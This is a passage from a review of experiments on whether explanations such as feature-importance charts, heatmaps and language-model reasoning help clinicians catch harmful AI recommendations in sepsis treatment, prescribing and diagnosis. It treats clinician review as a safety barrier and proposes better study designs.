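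Clinicians often doubted the advice without needing a chart to explain it. One lost faith in the system because it recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was not low. Another said that if the policy's advice about fluid differed from their own judgment, they would go to the bedside, raise the patient's legs to see whether the circulation improved, and do an ultrasound scan, which would check the advice independently.

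Nobody knows which recommendations were harmful, because the researchers had no standard for the right treatment. The seven clinicians who ignored the advice may have protected their patients or denied them a better treatment. The researchers consider negotiation the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance, because the clinicians who negotiated weighed several options and overrode parts of the advice for specific reasons. The researchers also note that negotiation may make decisions less consistent, because each clinician has to judge which parts of the advice to believe.

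### Partial acceptance and the idea of a barrier

The probability of failure on demand, as defined earlier, counts each harmful recommendation as either accepted or rejected, so it has no category for partial acceptance. Suppose that any dose above 0.15 would harm the patient whose doctor moved from 0.10 to 0.20 after the policy recommended 0.30. A yes-or-no count would record a success because the doctor did not accept the recommendation. But the review only reduced the overdose, and the doctor still moved from a safe dose to a harmful one.

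When a recommendation has two parts, it matters which part the doctor accepts. A policy might recommend a vasopressor and a large volume of fluid for a patient with fluid in the lungs. A doctor who gives only the vasopressor and one who gives only the fluid have both accepted half of the recommendation, but only the first has rejected the harmful part.

Negotiation can also produce a treatment that neither the doctor nor the policy would have chosen. Suppose the policy recommends a vasopressor and therefore little fluid, while the doctor would have given plenty of fluid and no vasopressor. If the doctor accepts the small volume of fluid but leaves out the vasopressor, the patient may get too little circulatory support. The study found some signs of such mixtures. When clinicians saw the policy's advice, their choices matched those of most senior doctors 50% of the time, down from 63% without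 it. Yet the clinician fully agreed with the policy in only 6 of the 36 decisions that differed from the senior doctors' choice. The study was too small to rule out chance.

Delay is another form of partial acceptance. One clinician did not object to a small vasopressor dose but would have started with fluid and added the drug within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. Waiting would give the clinician time to find out that a harmful dose was unnecessary, but it would harm a patient who needed the drug at once. A study that records only the first decision would count the delay as a rejection in either case.

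To properly measure how well clinicians block harmful recommendations, researchers would have to define an acceptable range for each treatment and its timing before the study begins. They could then count how often a harmful recommendation leads a clinician whose initial plan was within that range to give treatment outside it.

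## Experiments on treatment decisions with sound and harmful advice

The fourth premise of the argument is that clinicians who see an explanation reject more harmful advice without rejecting more sound advice. To test it, researchers have to give clinicians both kinds of advice, with and without explanations, and record what they prescribe. Few experiments on treatment come close to this design. In the closest one, clinicians did slightly worse on harmful advice when it came with a feature-based explanation, although that difference could be due to chance.

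### Right and wrong advice on antidepressants

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each patient had already tried one drug without success and had a medical condition that made some of the others unsuitable. Five specialists had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as 0 (worst choice), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). A clinician's score for a case was the rating of the drug they chose.

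Each clinician worked through 17 cases in random order. Five came without advice, and the other 12 came with a drug recommendation, supposedly from a machine learning model. Eight of the recommendations were sound and four were harmful, meaning that the specialists had rated the drug 0. One harmful recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease from high blood pressure, for whom guidelines recommend other drugs over it.

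The advice came in four forms:

- without an explanation
- with a placebo explanation, which said only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes
- with a feature-based explanation, which listed four items from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation
- with a heuristic explanation, which gave prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia

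| Average score (0 to 1) | Sound advice | Harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo explanation | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based explanation | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic explanation | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians' average score was 0.357 with no advice, 0.298 with harmful advice alone, and 0.262 with harmful advice and a feature-based explanation. The difference between the first and last scores was statistically significant. The difference between harmful advice with and without the explanation was not, and the 95% confidence intervals (0.214 to 0.310 with it, 0.250 to 0.345 without) largely overlap. Across all four forms together, harmful advice clearly led to worse choices than no advice, but the experiment does not establish that feature-based explanations added to the harm.

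The results still count against the fourth premise. If the explanation had fully protected clinicians from harmful advice, it would have raised their score by about 0.06, back to the level without advice. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the two sets of decisions as independent, puts the explanation's effect between −0.10 and +0.03, so a small benefit is possible but full protection is unlikely. The explanation also did not help clinicians use sound advice, since their scores on those decisions were almost the same with and without the explanation.

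Clinicians had little sense of when the advice had misled them. Their confidence averaged 3.67 on a five-point scale, both without advice and with harmful advice that came with a feature-based explanation. They did rate harmful recommendations as slightly less helpful than sound ones (3.40 against 3.52). Clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. Yet clinicians who knew more about machine learning tended to rate the advice as more useful and to make worse choices.

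These scores cannot be converted into a probability of failure on demand. A clinician who rejected the harmful drug but picked another bad one also scored 0. The screen always listed five drugs, and in the harmful cases Jacobs and colleagues changed only the top one, so clinicians had reasonable alternatives directly below it. A real system could easily recommend five bad options. Clinicians also usually have time to correct a poorly chosen antidepressant, but they may not have time to correct a vasopressor overdose.

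### Real doses from the AI Clinician

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, used doses recommended by the AI Clinician, whereas Jacobs and colleagues made up their recommendations. They showed 86 intensive care doctors patient cases from the Boston database and asked for fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour. Each doctor saw only the medical record for some patients. For the rest, the doctor also saw one of three things: the doses other doctors had given in the same patient state, the AI Clinician's dose, or that dose with a list of five important features.

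Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, so the researchers could measure how far each kind of information shifted prescriptions from those of doctors who saw only the patient's record.

| Information added to the record | Shift in fluid (mL per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI Clinician's dose | 90 | 0.05 |
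| AI Clinician's dose and five features | 85 | 0.05 |

Seeing the AI Clinician's dose changed what doctors prescribed, and adding the list of features didn't noticeably alter the size of that change. Doctors took about as long with the list (83 seconds per patient) as with the dose alone (79 seconds) or with no advice (83 seconds), which suggests that they spent little time studying the list.

This experiment measured how far the advice shifted doctors' doses. It could not measure error, because nobody had established the right dose for these patients. A shift of 90 mL per hour could have helped some patients and harmed others. The average could also hide the effect that the fourth premise predicts. Suppose explanations moved doctors 20 mL per hour closer to sound doses and kept them 20 mL per hour further from harmful ones. If the two kinds of advice were equally common, the average shift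 would be the same with and without explanations, even though the explanations had helped in both cases. The similar figures of 90 and 85 therefore show that the list did not make doctors more compliant overall, but not whether it made them better at telling sound advice from harmful advice.

The list was also a weak kind of feature importance. The AI Clinician assigns each patient to the state whose average values are closest to the patient's own. The software then listed the five features on which the patient was closest to the state's average, closest first. Suppose a patient with a lactate of 9 belongs to a state where the average is 3, while the patient's sodium exactly matches the state's average. Sodium would come first on the list and lactate would probably be missing. But lactate would be the most useful warning, because it is the reason to doubt that a dose chosen for this state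 suits this patient.

Several doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. On average, they rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5. Those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice any more closely, so Nagendran and colleagues warn against judging explanations by what clinicians say about them.

Average shifts can also hide risks to individual patients. When the recommended dose was higher than doctors would otherwise have given, their prescriptions varied more, and when it was lower, they varied less. An excessive recommendation may therefore lead a few doctors to raise the dose substantially while many barely change it.

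### A simulated intensive care unit

The same research group then ran an experiment in which they decided beforehand which doses were dangerous (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). They brought 38 intensive care doctors into a simulation suite at Imperial College London with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation on a large screen, and then chose again.

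The recommendations came from the researchers, not a real policy. Four were sound, and two were harmful because they were extreme overdoses or underdoses. One harmful recommendation was a much higher vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. After each case, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

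Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 harmful dose recommendations and 29% of the 152 sound ones, so they could clearly tell the two apart. But they let 17% of the harmful ones through, which is worse than the lowest grade for automatic safety systems in industry, where the probability of failure on demand can be at most 10%. Each sound dose they stopped would count as a spurious trip, meaning an unnecessary shutdown, in such a system.

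The paper's abstract gives a more favourable comparison, in which 92% of clinicians rejected harmful advice and 29% rejected sound advice. But the 92% includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion instead of stopping the dose, while the 29% counts only doctors who stopped it. The increase from 83% to 92% was not statistically significant. Asking for help would probably prevent only some of the harm, because the senior doctors in this study stopped only 83% of harmful recommendations.

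Several features of the experiment made harmful advice easier to catch than it would be on a ward. The harmful doses were extreme, and smaller errors would be much harder to recognise. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme doses may have inflated the share of harmful advice that doctors stopped. The doctors were also under no time pressure, and each had decided on a dose before seeing the advice. The researchers had told them that the system had not been tested at the bedside.

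Doctors who rejected the recommended dose sometimes still changed their own plan. Vasopressor prescriptions changed by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute after harmful advice, compared with 0.01 after sound advice. Fluid prescriptions changed less after harmful advice (40 mL per hour) than after sound advice (80 mL per hour). In some cases prescriptions clearly moved towards the harmful dose, mostly among doctors who then asked for a second opinion. Doctors requested a second opinion in 40% of cases before any recommendation and in 57% after a harmful recommendation.

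The researchers also tested whether a colleague could talk doctors out of a correct rejection. In one of the two harmful cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, then accepted a dose they had just decided to stop.

All of these decisions came with explanations. Beside each recommendation, the screen showed four at once:

- a sentence comparing the recommended treatment's Q-value with those of alternatives
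- the predicted change in short-term mortality if the dose changed
- the five most important features
- the three past patients who had influenced the recommendation most

Doctors always saw the advice with explanations, so the 83% does not show whether they would have stopped more or fewer harmful doses without the explanations.

### What the doctors looked at

The researchers fitted the doctors with eye-tracking glasses to find out whether they used the explanations. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed the results for the 19 of the 38 doctors whose glasses had worked properly. The two papers therefore describe one experiment and should not count as independent evidence.

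The study counted fixations, the brief moments when the eye rests on one spot. Doctors averaged 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was harmful and 704 when it was sound, a significant difference. Most of the increase was on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with harmful advice and 75 with sound advice. This increase of about a quarter could be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a real effect. Doctors did not look back at the chart, monitor or mannequin significantly more after harmful advice, which they might have done if they were investigating what had gone wrong.

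Relative to its size on the screen, doctors looked at feature importance the least of the four explanations. They looked at it about 3.3 times as much as they would have by chance, compared with 6.1 times for the influential past patients. Yet they rated the past patients as the least useful explanation. They may have looked at the past patients more because that explanation contained a lot of text, which takes longer to read than a chart. A short look at the feature-importance chart therefore does not prove that doctors ignored it.

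Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because the researchers used identical explanations for sound and harmful advice about the same patient. A doctor who studied all four explanations would have found no clue that the dose was dangerous, except perhaps a mismatch between the explanation and the dose. Nagendran and colleagues, who list this as a limitation, kept the explanations the same to avoid adding a second variable to a small exploratory study.

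### Improving on poor advice without feature importance

A newer trial used a real policy's mistakes but did not test feature-importance explanations. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) recruited 228 American critical care physicians for a preregistered experiment with six difficult sepsis patients. Their policy finds the 100 past patients most similar to the current one, groups them by the treatment they received, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate.

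Judged on past records, this policy did better than doctors overall, but its estimated advantage disappeared in some kinds of complicated cases, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. The researchers chose complicated cases for the experiment. Five experienced specialists, who did not see the policy's advice, rated every available treatment for each patient from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). The top-rated treatments counted as optimal.

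Each physician saw one of three types of advice, and decided one case without any:

| Type of advice | Optimal choices by physicians | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommended treatment did far better than they would have by following the recommendation. They also did better than physicians without advice, but that difference was not significant. The only significant difference between groups was that physicians who saw a single recommendation made better choices than those who saw a list of options to avoid.

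Physicians often took a poor recommendation and changed one part of it, much like the clinicians who negotiated with the AI Clinician in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*. One patient arrived with a kidney infection and a blood pressure of 71/53. Physicians who saw a recommendation for her were 24 percentage points more likely than those without advice to plan to add a vasopressor only if fluid did not work. The policy could not have recommended this because its options did not include conditional plans.

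Poor advice still influenced physicians' choices. Physicians chose the exact recommended treatment 26.8% of the time when they saw the recommendation, compared with 8.0% without advice. This increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. When the list of options to avoid wrongly included a good treatment, the share choosing a listed treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Physicians can therefore make good decisions on average while failing to filter out bad recommendations.

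The finding about adapted advice is also less certain than the main comparison. Sivaraman and colleagues added that analysis after collecting the data, and with only six patients, the best treatment may have been close to the policy's poor one by chance. A "poor" treatment was also not necessarily harmful, since it could be acceptable without being one of the best.

If physicians did improve on poor advice, they did so without a chart of important features. Some wrote that seeing the recommendation made them think again about the patient, as though "someone else was watching over me". This fits the possibility that any prompt to pause helps. But 23 participants asked for a causal explanation of the advice and 10 wanted to know which clinical features the system used, so many might have welcomed a chart. It is not known whether a chart would have raised or lowered the 56.3%.

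### The missing experiment

A direct test of explanations as a safeguard needs three things that no single one of these experiments has:

| Experiment | Researchers knew which advice was bad | Some decisions had no explanation to compare with | Feature importance came from the system giving the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nagendran and colleagues, AI Clinician doses | No | Yes | Yes, but only for the patient's state |
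| Festor and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | Yes | No feature importance shown | No feature importance shown |

Jacobs and colleagues wrote both the advice and the reasons for it, so the features could not reveal a model's error. Their experiment tests whether showing medically meaningful features next to a bad recommendation makes clinicians less likely to follow it, but not what happens when a real policy makes a mistake and software accurately reports which inputs led to it. A defender of explanations can fairly say that nobody has tried this with treatment advice.

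That defence is weaker for the many real errors that come with sensible-looking features, as when a policy gives too little fluid because the patient has poor kidney function. The invented explanations in the antidepressant study imitate real explanations of such errors reasonably well. The study is least informative about policies that rely on something visibly absurd, where the fourth premise is most likely to hold.

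Nagendran and colleagues describe four steps by which an explanation could help a clinician catch unsafe advice: the clinician sees the advice, sees the explanation, finds that the explanation is wrong or doesn't justify the advice, and rejects the advice. They cite an experiment with people outside medicine that casts doubt on the link between the last two steps. Advice influenced participants more when it was explained, but good and poor explanations had the same effect. Participants may have treated the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of quality.

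To separate these possibilities, they suggest an experiment with six arms. Advice would be either safe or unsafe, and each kind would come with a good explanation, a poor explanation or none. Three comparisons would then be especially useful:

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful advice with a good explanation and with none | Do explanations help clinicians catch harmful advice? |
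| Sound advice with a good explanation and with none | Do they also make clinicians reject more sound advice? |
| Good and poor explanations of the same advice | Do clinicians respond to the content or only to the presence of an explanation? |

The insulin study's test with shuffled explanations was a small version of the third comparison, but it did not separate harmful doses from sound ones.

Researchers would have to decide whether a "good" explanation of harmful advice is a faithful one, which may expose the error, or a plausible one, which may hide it. An experiment that put both kinds in the same arm could find no effect because their opposite effects cancelled out.

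Researchers could avoid this by starting with a real policy. A panel could judge its recommendations for real patients, as the specialists did for Sivaraman and colleagues, and researchers could compute Shapley values for both the sound and the harmful ones. For the poor explanations, they could show the values from a different patient. Clinicians would then face the policy's actual mix of errors, including any that the Shapley chart makes look reasonable, so the result would depend on how often the chart looks different when the dose is harmful. The experiment would therefore test the second premise as well as the fourth.

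Such an experiment would have to be larger than those so far. Suppose clinicians accept 17% of harmful recommendations without an explanation, as in the simulation, and a good explanation halves that. Researchers would need about 240 harmful recommendations in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level, if every decision were independent. The simulation had 76 in total. Three arms with harmful advice would require about 720, or 360 doctors who each saw two. Recruiting that many is feasible with online cases, since the newest sepsis trial recruited 228 physicians in under two months, but it would be difficult to run so many through a simulation suite.

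### Learning from patients' outcomes

Clinicians might need explanations less if experience taught them when to distrust a system. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this kind of learning in two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. The physicians decided whether to give an invented drug to each of 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physicians immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

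The labels were wrong, because the drug's effect was the same in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, physicians rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug as the correct answer.

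| | First experiment: high sensitivity | First experiment: low sensitivity | Second experiment: high sensitivity | Second experiment: low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct answer | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians believed the drug worked better for patients the system labelled as more sensitive. In the first, they withheld an effective drug from about 13 of the 30 patients with the low-sensitivity label. Since treatment raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, this would mean six or seven fewer recoveries. In the second experiment, physicians also failed to notice that the drug did nothing.

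Following the labels limited what the physicians could learn. In the second experiment, they treated about 23 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive. Most of the treated patients recovered, which made the drug look effective. With only about 7 untreated patients for comparison, the physicians had little evidence that the treated patients would have recovered without it. A doctor who usually follows a treatment policy faces the same difficulty.

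The treatment rates include the first few patients, when following the label was the only sensible choice, so the final ratings are better evidence of a failure to learn. Even those ratings may not reflect bias alone. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the system was validated or experimental. Doctors generally have good reason not to overturn an established classification after seeing 60 patients. The physicians might have become suspicious sooner with a familiar disease and a full medical record. They also received no explanations, so the experiments cannot show whether feature importance would have helped.

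Feedback on the advice does not guarantee that clinicians will distinguish right from wrong recommendations either. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians reviewed 21 invented cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Eleven recommendations were deliberately wrong, and participants learned after every case whether the advice had been right. Across all cases, they still accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones. They had reported less trust in the wrong advice before learning that it was wrong, so some of them may have accepted recommendations they already doubted. This was a small pilot study of mostly nurses, recruited through an online panel that did not verify their credentials, and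 judging a diagnosis is a different task from setting a dose.

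## Experiments on diagnosis and what they imply for treatment

Researchers have run larger experiments on explanations for diagnosis than for treatment, partly because a diagnosis usually has a known answer, so they can identify the wrong advice and count how often clinicians followed it. Explanations improved average accuracy in several of these experiments, but there is little sign that clinicians rejected more of the wrong advice.

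### Deliberately biased models

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from hospitals in 13 American states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without advice, to measure baseline accuracy. In six others, an AI model rated the likelihood of each disease, and in three of those six the researchers had deliberately biased the model.

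The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas the model had used. The biased model's heatmap highlighted bones outside the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age.

The Hospitalist, a news publication for hospital doctors, gives the changes from the baseline accuracy of 73%, in percentage points:

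| Advice from | Without heatmap (231 clinicians) | With heatmap (226 clinicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Heatmaps recovered 2.2 of those points, which was not a significant improvement and was too little to protect patients. Clinicians lost accuracy mainly by diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have, and the heatmaps did little to prevent this.

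This is stronger evidence against explanations than the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, which displayed made-up features. Here the heatmaps came from the models and looked wrong when the model was biased, so the second premise of the argument held. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice.

Clinicians may not have understood the explanations. A doctor cannot tell from a highlighted collarbone that the model is responding to the patient's age. A feature-importance chart would have been much clearer, because it would have listed "age" by name. But pneumonia is more common in old people, so a doctor could easily have accepted age as a good reason. The clinicians were also younger than average and were answering an online survey, so they may have looked less carefully than they would at the bedside.

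### A net gain that is not a barrier

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 257 medical students in Wuhan. The paper describes the task as diagnosis, but the students chose treatments. In one question, they picked one of five lipid-lowering drugs for a 68-year-old man who had once had a heart attack. All the questions came from a bank of 817 used in Chinese medical education and licensing, and each had one right answer.

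The advice came from GPT-4o, a language model that answered 73.4% of the 817 questions correctly. The students averaged 61.7% on ten questions without help. About half of them then saw GPT-4o's advice and explanation, and the rest saw only the advice. Before and after seeing the advice, students divided 100 points among the five drugs, and their accuracy was the number of points they gave the right drug.

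| Average points on the right drug | No explanation | Explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right (73% of cases) | 87.4 | 93.7 | +6.3 |
| Advice wrong (27% of cases) | 14.3 | 9.4 | −4.9 |

The net effect is:

(0.73 × 6.3) − (0.27 × 4.9) = 4.6 − 1.3 = 3.3 points

These figures replace the gain of 4.3 and loss of 4.6 in an earlier draft by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, *AI Transparency Paradox*.

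If all errors matter equally, a net gain of 3.3 points is a good reason to show explanations to students like these. It does not make the students' review a better barrier, because a barrier's probability of failure on demand depends only on what happens when the advice is wrong. When the advice was wrong, the explanations cut the points on the right drug by about a third. They acted like explanation A in the earlier invented example, which led clinicians to accept more advice, both right and wrong.

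If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would produce a net gain for any system that was right more than 44% of the time. For a system that was right 95% of the time, the gain would be 5.7 points. The average gain would therefore grow as the system improved, even though explanations would still make each wrong recommendation more dangerous. This calculation also gives a point lost to wrong advice the same weight as a point gained from right advice. If a lost point did more than about 3.5 times as much harm as a gained point did good, the explanations in this experiment would be harmful overall.

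The results also depended on which drug the student had favoured before seeing the advice:

| Student's first choice | Advice | Points without explanation | Points with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6 | 88.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9 | 3.6 |

The second row matters most for safety because these students knew the right answer and only had to keep it. With wrong advice alone, they had 35.7 points on the right drug, and adding an explanation lowered that by another 14.4. Nearly all of the benefit went to students who started with the wrong drug and received right advice.

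Khanna and colleagues also tested whether showing uncertainty helped. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the advice was wrong, explanations reduced the points students put on the right drug by 6.6 with probabilities and 3.1 without, so the researchers conclude that probabilities made the harm worse. But among students who saw explanations, those given probabilities still put 11.6 points on the right drug, compared with 7.3 for those given a single recommendation. The probabilities therefore helped somewhat, although explanations removed much of the benefit.

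The researchers think that students took a fluent explanation as a sign of accuracy, although GPT-4o writes just as fluently when it is wrong. Consistent with this, students who received wrong advice were more certain when it came with an explanation, averaging 0.89 compared with 0.84 without one, on a scale from 0.2 (all drugs equally likely) to 1 (complete certainty). But the students were not yet doctors and the system knew more than they did, so deferring to it was often reasonable. An experienced doctor might have more reason to keep a first choice.

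### Right answers with wrong explanations

Explanations can also contain mistakes. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues asked 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, to judge an AI system's findings on chest X-rays. Each participant looked at 80 images: 20 with the finding alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a text explanation, and 20 with both. The AI's findings were right 70% of the time. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct.

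This rating is different from faithfulness and from plausibility. It concerns whether the explanation is true of the patient. A text might correctly describe a cloudy patch in the lower left lung even if the patch is not the pneumonia that the system reported. Kayser and colleagues named the four possible combinations:

| | Explanation mostly incorrect | Explanation mostly correct |
|---|---|---|
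| Advice wrong | Revealing | Misleading |
| Advice right | Confusing | Convincing |

Explanations helped when their quality matched the quality of the advice. In the revealing and convincing cases, participants who saw a heatmap and text together were 6.3 percentage points more accurate than those who saw no explanation. In the other two cases, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heatmaps. Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four formats, so the average alone would not have shown these effects.

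When the advice was wrong, participants were least accurate with text alone, scoring 6.2 points lower than with heatmaps and 7.3 points lower than with both. If the text was mostly correct but the advice was wrong, they were 10.1% more likely to agree with the system than if they saw no explanation. Yet they liked text best, and they thought the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same image classifier.

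The revealing cases are good evidence that an explanation can expose an error. Kayser and colleagues also found that wrong advice generally came with less accurate explanations, as the second premise requires. But they chose their cases to include explanations of every quality, so the experiment does not show how often each combination of advice and explanation quality would occur in a hospital.

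When a treatment policy gives harmful advice, the explanation shown with it is probably accurate in most cases, and that combination is misleading. For example, a feature-importance chart can correctly show that a patient's lactate is 4 even if the recommended dose is dangerous.

### Clinicians who resisted wrong advice

A newer study gives a better picture of clinicians. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how people use AI to diagnose skin diseases, one with 623 members of the public and the other with 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the work on August 4, 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

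Participants saw a photograph and the AI system's prediction, either with a confidence level only, with similar images, with a heatmap, or with an explanation written by a language model. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that wrong advice did not mislead the clinicians and that they did best when they saw the prediction without any explanation. The language model's explanations improved their accuracy least.

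Members of the public became more accurate too, but mostly by deferring to a system that was usually right. They trusted the language model's explanations whether right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Those who did worst without help deferred most.

Xu suggests that clinicians reach their own diagnosis and check the AI against it, whereas other people use the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the two groups' tasks also differed. The public only had to decide whether a mole was cancerous, while the clinicians had to list possible diseases.

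The study is evidence that a clinician's review can guard against wrong advice. It is not evidence that explanations make the review more effective, because the clinicians resisted wrong advice without them. The sepsis physicians who improved on poor recommendations also had no feature-importance chart.

It is unclear why these clinicians resisted wrong advice when those in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment lost 11 points. The kinds of error may have differed, since Jabbour and colleagues built models that were wrong in a consistent and medically believable way. The timing of the advice may also matter, since Xu and colleagues found that both groups did worse with wrong advice if they saw it before making their own diagnosis.

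### The cost of ignoring right advice

Clinicians can also harm patients by rejecting good advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees from ten countries to look for brain bleeds on 50 CT scans. In separate sessions, each participant read every scan once without AI, once with the AI's answer, and once with its answer and annotations.

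Ignoring correct advice lowered performance more than following incorrect advice did. Annotations made readers less likely to ignore correct advice and made them more accurate and confident, especially when the bleeding was hard to see. This benefits patients whose bleeding the doctor would otherwise have missed.

Underreliance can cause more errors than overreliance even when readers are poor at catching the AI's mistakes. Suppose the AI is right about 90 scans in 100. Readers who reject 10% of its right answers make 9 errors, and if they also accept half of its wrong answers, they make 5 more. The abstract reports that the annotations reduced underreliance but mentions no similar effect on overreliance.

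With a treatment policy, the balance between catching harmful advice and wrongly rejecting sound advice depends on how good the doctor's own plan is. Rejecting sound advice may harm patients less in treatment than in diagnosis, because a doctor who rejects a sound vasopressor dose may choose another that is just as good, whereas a reader who wrongly rejects a diagnosis of bleeding misses the bleed.

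Some favourable experiments included no wrong advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, the researchers used only correct advice to keep the study short, and they acknowledge that clinicians might do worse with a real algorithm that makes mistakes.

### Explanations written by language models

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for written explanations. In the study, 101 American radiologists each typed a diagnosis for 20 cases, working from a short history and at least one CT or MRI image per case. A control group had no help. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief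 reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors to identify and correct the model's errors. Their other results give less support to this:

| What the radiologists saw | How often GPT-4 was right | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
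|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 63.3% or 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |

Where the table gives two percentages, the first is for cases with a correct explanation and the second for cases with an incorrect one. With step-by-step reasoning, a wrong diagnosis always had a wrong explanation, so the percentages to compare are 30.4% and 30.6%. The radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with and without the reasoning.

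Some of the 7.2 points came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only cases where GPT-4's advice was equally accurate in every group, the reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases where help made the most difference, and a statistical model that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favoured the reasoning. The trial is decent evidence that written reasoning can make radiologists more accurate, but not that it helps them reject wrong diagnoses.

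Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses followed its first suggestion most of the time even when that suggestion was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so readers stop thinking of diagnoses that are not on it. This is a reason for caution in designing systems that offer more options.

### Images, text and feature importance

None of these experiments tested a feature-importance chart of the kind that a treatment policy would display, so some of their findings may not carry over:

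- **Heatmaps.** The clinicians who missed the biased models' mistakes might have done better with named features, at least if the feature was plainly irrelevant.
- **Annotated scans.** A reader who sees a mark on a scan can look at that spot for blood. A bar labelled "lactate" offers nothing similar to inspect, because looking up the lactate result does not show whether the dose is right.
- **Written explanations.** The students' losses and the overreliance in *Fool Me Once?* came from fluent text. A plain bar chart may be less persuasive. But some designers already add text to their policies' recommendations.

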